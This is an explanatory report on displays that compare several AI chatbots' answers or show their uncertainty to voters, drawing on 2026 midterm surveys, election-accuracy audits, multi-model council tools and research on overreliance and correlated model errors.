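# Displaying disagreement among AI models and their uncertainty to political users

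## The displays, the voters who use AI, and the basic terms

A person who asks an AI chatbot about an election usually gets a single answer in fluent prose, with little sign of whether another chatbot would have replied differently or how likely the answer is to be right. Two kinds of interface are designed to provide this information. A *comparison display* shows several AI models' answers to the same question and marks where they agree or differ. The models shown together form a *panel*. An *uncertainty display* uses words, a number, a colour or a label to show how likely an AI answer is to be right. Designers of both want users to believe the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. This is hard to achieve, or even measure, in politics because many political questions mix facts with judgements about what people ought to want.

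### Who asks chatbots about elections

In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that the US midterms of November 2026 might be the first American elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. Estimates of how many did so vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults in which 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections (11% of those under 50, 4% of those older). According to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, the polling firm Change Research found in May that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites a survey in which 40% of adults had used AI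 for election-related information. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap.

Of the people in Pew's 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood, 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, and 40% wanted help with practical matters such as registration and polling places. Requests for a recommendation look far rarer in the logs of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 of its conversations from one week of the campaign. In that week, 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Both findings can be true because Pew counted people who had done something at least once, while Anthropic counted conversations.

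Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most election users wanted information, but people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Some of the voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* said they turn to AI for such obscure contests because the decline of local news has left them few other places to look.

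Researchers at Yale studied about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in states with Senate races, and 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate, according to *دراسة أميركية*, an account of the study in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

Some voters already compare chatbots' answers themselves. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, told NPR that he often checks what one chatbot says about local candidates against another. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*, David Rand, a professor of information science and marketing at Cornell University, recommends putting the same question to a few models and, if one answer differs, asking that model why and inspecting the differences. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University, who studies how AI shapes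 people's experience of the world, told NPR that checking with a second model is better than asking the same model twice, but that he had seen no evidence that the method is effective. His reservation also applies to comparison displays, which automate the method Rand recommends.

### How often the answers are wrong

Dewey Square Group, a firm commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), audited seven chatbot products during the campaign: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. It used real voter questions about projected winners, policy platforms, candidate comparisons, candidates' backgrounds, controversies and voting rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports the October results. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9%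 of answers could lead a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Three quarters of the clear errors came from Claude and Copilot. According to NPR, a third of Claude's answers to questions about voting were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

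Those rates allow a rough estimate of how much comparing two models could help a voter. Suppose Claude errs on a third of voting questions and ChatGPT on a tenth, and suppose (generously) that their errors are unrelated. Both would then be wrong on about 3% of questions, and exactly one would be wrong on about 37%. Comparing the two and checking an official source whenever they differed would reduce the share of wrong answers a voter accepts from 10%, with ChatGPT alone, to about 3%, but the voter would have to check more than a third of questions. The benefit would be smaller if the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

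Anthropic disputed how IFPG had tested Claude. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that IFPG had gathered some of its data through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG answered that it had run a separate internal study and found Claude's responses comparable through the API and the web interface. That is the right test to run, but NPR reported no figures from it, so an outsider cannot judge how similar the responses were.

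Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* records that a Meta spokesperson raised this objection in 2024, calling an API test of the company's Llama 2 model "meaningless". Independent researchers at Princeton share the worry, noting on CITP Blog that the consumer products add instructions, search tools and memories of earlier conversations that a bare API call lacks. The Claude figures are also harder to interpret because an October sample could mix answers from before and after a change in Claude's sources. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 14 that Claude would begin later that month to answer questions about polling places and identification using data compiled by Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information from state and local election sources.

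Other testers found very different error rates. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers basic voter questions, such as the date of a primary or the location of a polling place. CyberScoop reported that 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors in the 2025 round, and that neither made any in follow-up tests in three states in 2026. Even so, the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that the platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The startup Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to election questions, though it used its own AI model as the grader. It also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy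 and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Chatbots' error rates on elections vary with the questions, the product, the month and the grader.

The Princeton group repeated its audit a week after the vote, measuring advice, sources and slant but not accuracy. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. Citations to Democracy Works, which appeared in 78% of voting-advice answers before the vote, had disappeared. Models tested in a display before an election may therefore behave differently afterward.

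### A deadline and a ballot measure

The question "When is the last day I can register to vote?" has a right answer, which a state office publishes. In an exchange that NPR saw, Claude answered a question about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district with deadlines for online and mail registration that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed them could have lost the chance to register that way. Telling voters that registration closes earlier than it does is also harmful. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, but PBS reported that in a 2024 test, four of five chatbots wrongly said voters could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. A voter who compared those five would have found that most gave the wrong answer.

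The other question is "Should I vote for the measure to raise the minimum wage?" In this example, a state ballot measure would raise the wage from $12 to $17 an hour over three years. The measure's legal effect is a matter of fact. How many workers would earn more and how many would lose hours or jobs are also factual questions, but the evidence may support a wide range of answers. Whether the gains justify the losses depends on how much weight a voter gives to each. This makes the question of how to vote a *value-laden question*, meaning one whose answer depends partly on what people ought to want.

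Two models can disagree about the wage measure without either being mistaken. One may emphasize earnings and the other small employers, perhaps because of a *political lean*, a systematic tilt of a model's answers towards one side. Such tilts can be large when a tester forces a choice. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok and an OpenAI model, queried through their APIs, named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of nearly 500 races. A single answer can also misplace the emphasis. Claude gave Marketplace's reporter plenty of useful information about a real California measure on campaign finance, but summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the topic for years, thought it was about the influence of big money in politics.

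### Three kinds of display

*Side-by-side answers* are the simplest comparison display. The interface shows several models' replies next to each other, as some commercial products do, and the reader compares them. The argument for this display is that a second answer can expose an error the reader would not suspect from the first. If two answers give different registration deadlines, for example, the reader has a reason to look the date up. For the wage measure, the hope is that readers see considerations that a single model would have left out. Readers get these benefits only if they read the answers, which can be long. CITP Blog found that ChatGPT's answers to voting-advice questions averaged 506 words before the election, so three answers of that length would total about 1,500 words for one ballot item.

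*Disagreement flags* spare the user most of that. Software marks the points on which the panel splits, or a further model, called a *synthesizer*, reads the panel's answers and summarizes where they agree and differ. Flags are meant to direct users' limited attention to the answers most worth checking. This works only if differences go with errors and the absence of a flag is a fair sign that an answer is safe. In the Nevada case a flag would have appeared, but it would have shown four models supporting the wrong answer. Some of the apparent disagreement between two models would also appear between two runs of the same model. Princeton's researchers had two AI judges rate the partisan slant of ChatGPT's answers on a seven-point scale. On questions about local election news, two answers from the same account under the same settings differed by a point or more 24% of the time, according to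 CITP Blog.

*Expressed uncertainty* needs only one model. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, lists three forms: numbers such as confidence scores, visual cues such as coloured highlights, and language such as hedging. The argument for showing uncertainty is that users who know how likely an answer is to be right can decide how far to trust it and when to check it. A "60% sure" label beside a registration deadline has a clear meaning, provided that about 60% of answers with that label are right. The label also makes sense beside an estimate of job losses from the wage measure, but it is unclear what the 60% would refer to if the label appeared beside "you should vote yes".

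### Measuring whether a display helps

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Underreliance* means rejecting one that is right, and *appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a hurried voter may distrust a chatbot and still act on its answer to save time. Asking people in an experiment how much they trust a display therefore does not measure how much they rely on it.

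The usual way to measure it takes three steps. A participant answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Two rates come out of this:

- The switch rate: among cases where the participant began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the participant moved to the right answer.
- The keep rate: among cases where the participant began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the participant held on to the right answer.

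Passi and colleagues use a related pair of measures, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Correct AI reliance is the percentage of right AI outputs that users agree with, and correct self-reliance is the percentage of wrong outputs that they disagree with. These measures are looser, since agreement counts towards correct AI reliance even when the advice changed nothing, as when a chatbot confirms a registration deadline the user already knew.

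A hypothetical experiment shows how much these measures can differ. Participants make 200 decisions about registration deadlines, and the chatbot's advice is right in 150 of them. In 90 of those 150, the participant began with the right date and kept it. In the other 60, the participant began with a wrong date and switched to the right one 30 times. The switch rate is therefore 50%, but correct AI reliance is 120 out of 150, or 80%. In the 50 cases with wrong advice, the participant began with the right date 20 times and kept it 12 times, a keep rate of 60%. In the other 30, the participant began with a wrong date and ended with the chatbot's wrong date 24 times and a different wrong date 6 times. Correct self-reliance includes those 6 cases as well as the 12 in which the participant kept the right date, so it is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Overreliance is the remaining 64%.

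If a warning made everyone warier, the keep rate might rise from 12 to 18 out of 20, while switches to right advice might fall from 30 to 20 out of 60. Overreliance would drop from 64% to 52%, which would look like success if reported alone, but participants would finish with 128 right answers instead of 132. Because the advice was right three times out of four, general suspicion would lose more right answers than it saved. A useful display has to make people warier of the wrong answers in particular, and experimenters can tell whether it does only if they report both rates, or at least final accuracy beside one of them.

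Scoring reliance by outcome can count a sensible decision as a mistake. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time on a task where a person is right 60% of the time, accepting its answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong. Passi and colleagues therefore cite Fok and Weld's (2023) distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the particular answer was right, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the user. For the registration deadline, the sensible strategy is to check the date the state publishes rather than treat the chatbot's answer or one's memory as final.

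Both ways of grading need a standard of correctness, and the wage measure provides only a partial one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct or subjective, and that overreliance is harder to detect without a clear benchmark. An experimenter can score what participants believe about the measure's text, and perhaps their estimates of how many workers it would cover. For the vote itself, the experimenter would have to record something else, such as whether the final choice fits the priorities the participant stated before seeing any advice.

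## How several answers become a comparison

A comparison display has to turn several pieces of prose into a short statement such as "two of these three models agree". This takes five steps: choosing the panel, sending the question, cutting the answers into claims, deciding which claims match, and presenting the result. Some systems leave several of these steps to a single model. A mistake at any step can make the display show a false disagreement or hide a real one.

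### Four systems

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on February 5, 2026. The first panel was Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to AlgeriaTech. A synthesizer reads the three answers and writes a combined one. Gend's *Perplexity Model Council* (2026) describes a table showing where the models agree, where they differ and which points only one of them makes. Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, on the company's help site, explains that users can swap models in and out of the panel. The feature works only on the web and only for subscribers to the Max plans, which cost consumers $200 a month or $2,000 a year.

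Microsoft gave the same name to a feature of Researcher, the agent in its Copilot assistant that writes long reports from the web and a user's work files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes how one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report with its own facts and citations. A judge model, not named in the post, then writes a cover letter on where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds.

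Few voters could use it, because Microsoft requires a Copilot licence, membership of its Frontier early-access programme and an administrator who has allowed Anthropic's models. Microsoft's *RM553213* (2026), the feature's roadmap entry, moved general release from July to December 2026, after the midterms. Access may be looser in practice, since Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* reports that the option had already appeared on one of the site's business test accounts.

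Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released the code for LLM Council in November 2025 (LLM means large language model). He describes it as a small web app that runs on the user's computer and reaches the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models (quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, 2025). Anyone with some technical skill can set it up, but VentureBeat notes that Karpathy said he would not support it. The default panel has four models. Each one answers the question, then ranks all the answers, including its own, with the names removed, as the software company VirtusLab found in its review. A "chairman" model receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the final response.

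The fourth system, *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a research prototype that merges answers from DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Doubao and Gemini and colours the parts that only one model produced. The paper also explains how the prototype cuts and matches the text, while Perplexity and Microsoft do not explain how their systems do this on their product pages.

### Choosing the panel and sending the question

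LLMartini automatically chooses how many models answer each request. A classifier sorts each request into content generation, content editing, information retrieval or problem solving. Creative requests go to all four models, and the rest go to the two that rank highest for that type of task. The rankings come from the likes and dislikes of 19 people who used an earlier prototype for a week. Those people had said that one or two models were enough for factual questions because the answers vary little.

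That is a risky assumption for a registration deadline. Four of the five chatbots in the Nevada test were wrong, so a panel of two would probably have contained no correct answer.

Models given the same prompt may still work from different sources. In Microsoft's version, each model does its own research. One might find the state's current election page and another a news article from 2022, and the cover letter would then report a disagreement between models when the difference was between two web pages. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by giving three models the same instructions and no access to search. That solution does not suit voters, who need current information. A designer could instead give every model the same retrieved pages, but an outdated page might then mislead them all. Showing the source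 and date behind each claim would at least let the reader see why two answers differ.

### Cutting and matching a deadline

Once LLMartini has the answers, another model assesses how much they differ. If they differ too much, the interface shows them side by side. Otherwise, the model divides each answer into blocks suited to the task, then into smaller units of meaning. For a factual request, the blocks include the information, a summary and the references. Units with the same meaning become one uncoloured passage, while a unit found in only one model's answer keeps that model's colour. When two units cover the same point but differ in meaning, the interface keeps both, and the reader switches between them with arrows.

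Suppose a state closes online and mail registration on October 19 for the election of November 3, 2026, but lets people register in person through Election Day. A voter asks, "When is the last day I can register to vote?" The state and the three answers below are invented.

- Model A: "You must register online or by mail by October 19."
- Model B: "Online and mail registration close 15 days before the election, but you can register in person through Election Day."
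- Model C: "The deadline is October 5. Dates can change, so check with your election office."

A careful pipeline would produce this table:

| Claim | Model A | Model B | Model C | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online and mail deadline | October 19 | 15 days before the election (October 19) | October 5, method not stated | A and B agree; C conflicts |
| In-person registration | Not mentioned | Through November 3 | Not mentioned | Only B |
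| Advice to check | None | None | Ask the election office | Only C |

Software could make several mistakes when turning these answers into a comparison. "October 19" and "15 days before the election" are the same date, but software that compares wording would count them as different. It might also treat "October 19" and "October 5" as a near match, because only the number differs. Model C's answer doesn't specify which kind of registration it means, so the software has to guess which row its date belongs in. A table that listed only dates would also omit Model C's advice to check, which may be the most useful sentence in the three answers.

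The voter asked for the last day to register, which is November 3. Only Model B gives that date, and the most common date on the panel is October 19. A display that reported the majority view would therefore give the voter the wrong answer, even though two of the three models made no factual error.

One way to avoid matching errors is to leave the judgement to the reader. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that shows every answer in full. It can highlight phrases that recur across answers or words that appear in only one, and line up sentences with similar wording and positions. In a study with 24 participants and eight case studies, these features let participants make some comparisons they had thought too difficult to attempt. Users still judged for themselves whether a difference was one of style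 or content. Highlighting would draw a voter's eye to the two dates, but the voter would still have to work out that "15 days before" means October 19.

### Cutting and matching a ballot measure

The wage measure is harder, because two claims can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose a voter asks the same panel whether to vote for the measure and gets these invented answers:

- Model A: "The measure would raise the minimum wage from $12 to $17 over three years. About 300,000 people earn less than $17 and would get a raise. Job losses would probably be small. If higher pay for the lowest earners matters most to you, vote yes."
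- Model B: "The wage would reach $17 in the third year. The state could lose up to 20,000 jobs. If you care most about small employers, vote no."
- Model C: "I can't recommend a vote. The measure would raise the minimum wage to $17 in steps. About 450,000 workers could gain, counting those just above $17 whose pay would also rise. Studies disagree about jobs."

| Point | Model A | Model B | Model C | Relation |
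|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | $12 to $17 over three years | $17 in the third year | $17 in steps | Same |
| Workers who gain | 300,000 | Not mentioned | 450,000 | Different definitions |
| Jobs | Small losses | Up to 20,000 lost | Studies disagree | Possibly compatible |
| How to vote | Yes, if low pay matters most | No, if small employers matter most | No recommendation | Different priorities |

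A simple matcher would report conflicts in three of the four rows, but all three would be misleading. The two counts of workers can both be right, since one includes people already earning slightly more than $17. In a state with three million jobs, 20,000 would be fewer than 1%, so A and B may be giving the same estimate in different tones. The two voting recommendations are conditional, and a voter could accept both.

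Model C's refusal does not fit neatly into the categories of same, different and contradictory. Under LLMartini's rules, it would appear in C's colour like any other unique contribution, because it comes from a single model. A display that left it out and counted only the remaining answers would show an even split between yes and no. C's statement that studies disagree is similarly hard to classify, because it describes the evidence and is not a vote against either A or B.

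### When the synthesizer drops a point or takes a side

According to Castellano, Perplexity's synthesizer resolves the three answers into one. This helps with a question about a deadline, if the synthesizer picks the right date. For the wage measure, choosing yes or no would require weighing workers' pay against small employers' costs, which is what the voter has to decide.

A synthesizer can also lose a point that only one model made, such as Model B's in-person deadline. Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 research questions in fields such as finance, law and medicine. In their system, an "analyst" model takes notes on three answers, recording agreements, conflicts and named sources. It is instructed that agreement alone does not establish truth. A "writer" model then writes the final answer from the question and the notes, without seeing the original answers. Of the points that graders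 wanted and only one of the three answers contained, the final answer kept 51.1%, compared with 43.7% when a single model merged the answers directly. Even the better method lost almost half.

The combined answers scored 70.98 on average, only 0.47 points above the best single model, Claude Opus 5, and that gap is well within the margin of error. The advantage of the notes over direct merging is also uncertain, because it reversed on the 68 questions where the returned model labels matched. A reviewer can still read the notes to find where a detail disappeared.

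These scores measure the quality of the final answers. They do not separately measure whether a summary reports agreement and disagreement correctly, which a display also needs. Microsoft's announcement leaves this out too. It gives benchmark gains for Critique, a companion feature in which one model reviews another's draft, but no results for Council.

A synthesizer may also favour one answer because it resembles its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls the tendency of models to prefer their own responses when acting as judges "self-preference bias". The evidence for it is mixed:

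- *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured it in two Llama models that judged summaries of news articles. They scored 0.258 and 0.238 on a scale where zero means no preference, and further training reduced the bias.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses several frontier models as graders, found no strong pattern of graders favouring their own model family.
- Karpathy said that the models in his council were often willing to pick another model's answer over their own, according to VentureBeat. They consistently ranked GPT-5.1 highest, while he found it too wordy and preferred Gemini.

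Karpathy's experience suggests that models may share tastes that their users lack, though this is one person's impression from reading book chapters. His system removes the names from the answers in the ranking round, but this gives less protection if a model can recognize its own style. His default chairman, Gemini 3, is also on the panel, so it has to weigh its own answer against the others. Wu and colleagues avoided this by giving the analyst and writer roles to Grok 4.6, which had not answered the questions.

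An outside synthesizer can still have a political lean. If it leans towards higher minimum wages, its summary may present Model A's point about pay as the main finding and Model B's point about jobs as a caveat. Designers could check for this by running the same answers through several synthesizers and comparing the summaries.

### What LLMartini's users did

Shi and colleagues tested LLMartini on 18 people with an average age of about 25. Each person completed 12 tasks with it and 12 by switching between chatbots in separate tabs or apps. They averaged 2.59 minutes per task with LLMartini and 3.40 minutes when switching. They rated LLMartini's usability at 76 out of 100, compared with 50 for switching, and their mental workload at 41 with LLMartini and 60 when switching.

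The study shows that merging saves effort, but it cannot show that merging leads to better answers, because a task ended when the participant had a result they found acceptable. Someone who quickly accepted a wrong deadline would have counted as a fast success. Some participants also said that LLMartini dropped details from long answers, so they had to go back to the originals.

Some participants used the merged passages to filter for quality, assuming that claims found in several models' answers were reliable. The interface encourages this, since the researchers left merged text uncoloured partly to signal "high consensus and reliability". Perplexity likewise tells users on its help page that they can "move forward with confidence" where models converge. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

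### Disagreement between models and between runs

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, as the Princeton audit found with ChatGPT, because it generates words partly at random. A display based on one answer from each model cannot show whether a difference comes from this randomness or from a real difference between the models.

Suppose two models each answer October 19 in 80% of runs and October 5 in the other 20%. If a display showed one answer from each, the answers would differ 32% of the time, and the user might conclude that one model was better informed. Running each model ten times would reveal that they behave the same way, but it would require ten times as many queries and take more space to show.

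*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that variation within one model's answers mostly reflects ambiguity in the data, while disagreement between models reveals gaps in what a model has learned. Combining the two measures estimated uncertainty better than methods based on one model's consistency alone. According to the paper, disagreement between models exaggerates uncertainty when a question has several correct answers and understates it when the models learned from similar data. Questions about a ballot measure often have several correct answers.

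*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares models with less computation. It has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how improbable that answer is according to the second model. The first model has to answer only once, and the second does not have to write anything. The score covers the whole answer, however, so a voter would learn that something might be wrong but not which claim to check.

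When one model repeats an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a small exploratory test in which three Claude models answered 48 difficult science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with an average consistency score of 0.94 out of 1, but its most common answer was right on only 58% of the questions. A voter who asks one chatbot for the registration deadline ten times and gets October 5 every time still needs to check the date.

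For the wage measure, repeated runs can show whether a model's recommendation is consistent. If Model A recommended yes in six of ten runs and no in the other four, a table built from a single run would present one of those results as the model's position.

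## How often different models make the same mistake

Asking different chatbots seems like a stronger check than asking one repeatedly, because a second company's model might get right what the first gets wrong. The extra answers are less useful the more often the models make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The voters' errors must be independent, meaning that knowing one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. The majority of an odd-sized group is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

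If five independent models are each right 80% of the time, exactly three of them are right on 20.5% of questions, exactly four on 41.0%, and all five on 32.8%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time and makes fewer than a third as many errors as a single model.

The theorem also implies that a larger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority when each model is more likely to get the question wrong than right. Models with good overall accuracy can still face such questions. Same-day registration in Nevada may have been one, since four of the five chatbots in the 2024 test got it wrong.

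### How many models a panel is worth

AI models often have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. The correlation between two models' errors, r, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the models err on exactly the same questions. For a panel of n models with an average correlation of r, the *effective number of models* is:

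n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of the share of models that are right, which is p(1 − p)/n for n independent models that are each right with probability p. A correlation of r between the models multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. The effective number of models is the size of an independent panel with the same variance.

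Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation, r, cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a panel of models can be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a panel in which a hidden shared factor pushes all the models towards the right or the wrong answer together. If each model is right 80% of the time and the shared factor gives their underlying scores a correlation of 0.6, the paper's formula implies that the majority would be wrong on about 14% of yes/no questions, however many models were added.

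Suppose a voter asks three models, "Can I register at my polling place on Election Day?" Before seeing any answers, the voter thinks yes and no are equally likely. Each model is right 80% of the time, and all three say yes. What that agreement is worth depends on how the models came to agree:

| How the models produce their answers | All three right | All three wrong | Odds that the shared answer is right |
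|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 to 1 |
| From one shared draw half the time, independently otherwise | 65.6% | 10.4% | About 6 to 1 |
| Always from one shared draw | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

A "shared draw" means that all three models repeat one answer from a common source, which is right 80% of the time. In the last row, the second and third models add no evidence, so the voter has the same 4 to 1 odds as with a single model. This is *false consensus*, agreement that looks like independent confirmation but comes from shared data, training or political lean.

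The models also agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative. All three would agree on 52% of questions in the first row, 76% in the second and 100% in the third. Three copies of one model would always agree, so a user who takes constant agreement as a sign that the panel is reliable could be mistaken.

The effective number can slightly overstate how reliable a unanimous answer is. In the middle row, the correlation is 0.5, so the three models count as 1.5 independent ones. That many independent votes would give odds of 8 to 1, but the actual odds are about 6 to 1.

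### How often the wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

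More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. According to the Helm regression, an average pair from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. Replacing a panel's weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to match.

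The random baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, which is rarely true. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared each pair of models with the rest of a group of 38, so that a wrong answer common to most models would not count as a special link between two of them. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts. For a user, though, a wrong answer that every model tends to give is just as misleading as one that two models learned from the same source.

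*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That looks worse than the Helm result, but the two figures are hard to compare because the Colombian one is given without the rate expected by chance.

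Models also share mistakes outside exams. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify what students were getting wrong in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. A user who saw only the models' answers could reasonably have overestimated their accuracy.

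### Whether the majority beats the best model

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people, using human answers to this task and two similar ones. Those panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people.

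If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Changing the wording of the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, so some "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent models.

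Kohli tested older models from the three companies that supplied Perplexity's first Model Council and found correlations of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52 between them. By the formula, those three would count as about 1.4 independent models. Newer models might differ, but displaying three company names clearly does not guarantee three independent opinions.

In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already uses the best model. But the models averaged only about 0.75, and the majority vote beat 11 of them, so someone choosing a chatbot at random would do better with the vote. Even so, if 15 models of average accuracy had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

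At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. This is a reason to show each model's answer and not just the majority verdict, since the right answer will usually be on the screen. But when only one model disagrees with the rest, users can't tell from its answer alone whether it is right.

### Why models share errors

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation. If many websites copied an outdated registration deadline, several companies could train their models on the same mistake. Models may also share a base model or an architecture. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched 6.6 percentage points more often when models came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often when they had the same base architecture.

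Users cannot always see such connections. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A panel that included both would give users little more than one opinion, even though the brands differ.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Manrique and colleagues think that models of similar ability have learned similar things. Strong models have learned the easy material, so the questions they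 miss may be the same hard ones.

Some apparent shared errors come from faults in the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* made a small comparison of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, in which all four missed the same six of 46 science questions. On one of these, the answer key listed B but every model chose D, so the key may have been wrong. Accurate models would be especially likely to agree on an answer that a faulty key marks wrong, which could partly explain the link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and correlated errors.

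Faults in the test probably do not explain all the shared mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered the same 14 of the 46 questions wrongly, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%). The rate expected by chance was 38%, given each model's tendency to favour certain option letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could have been chance.

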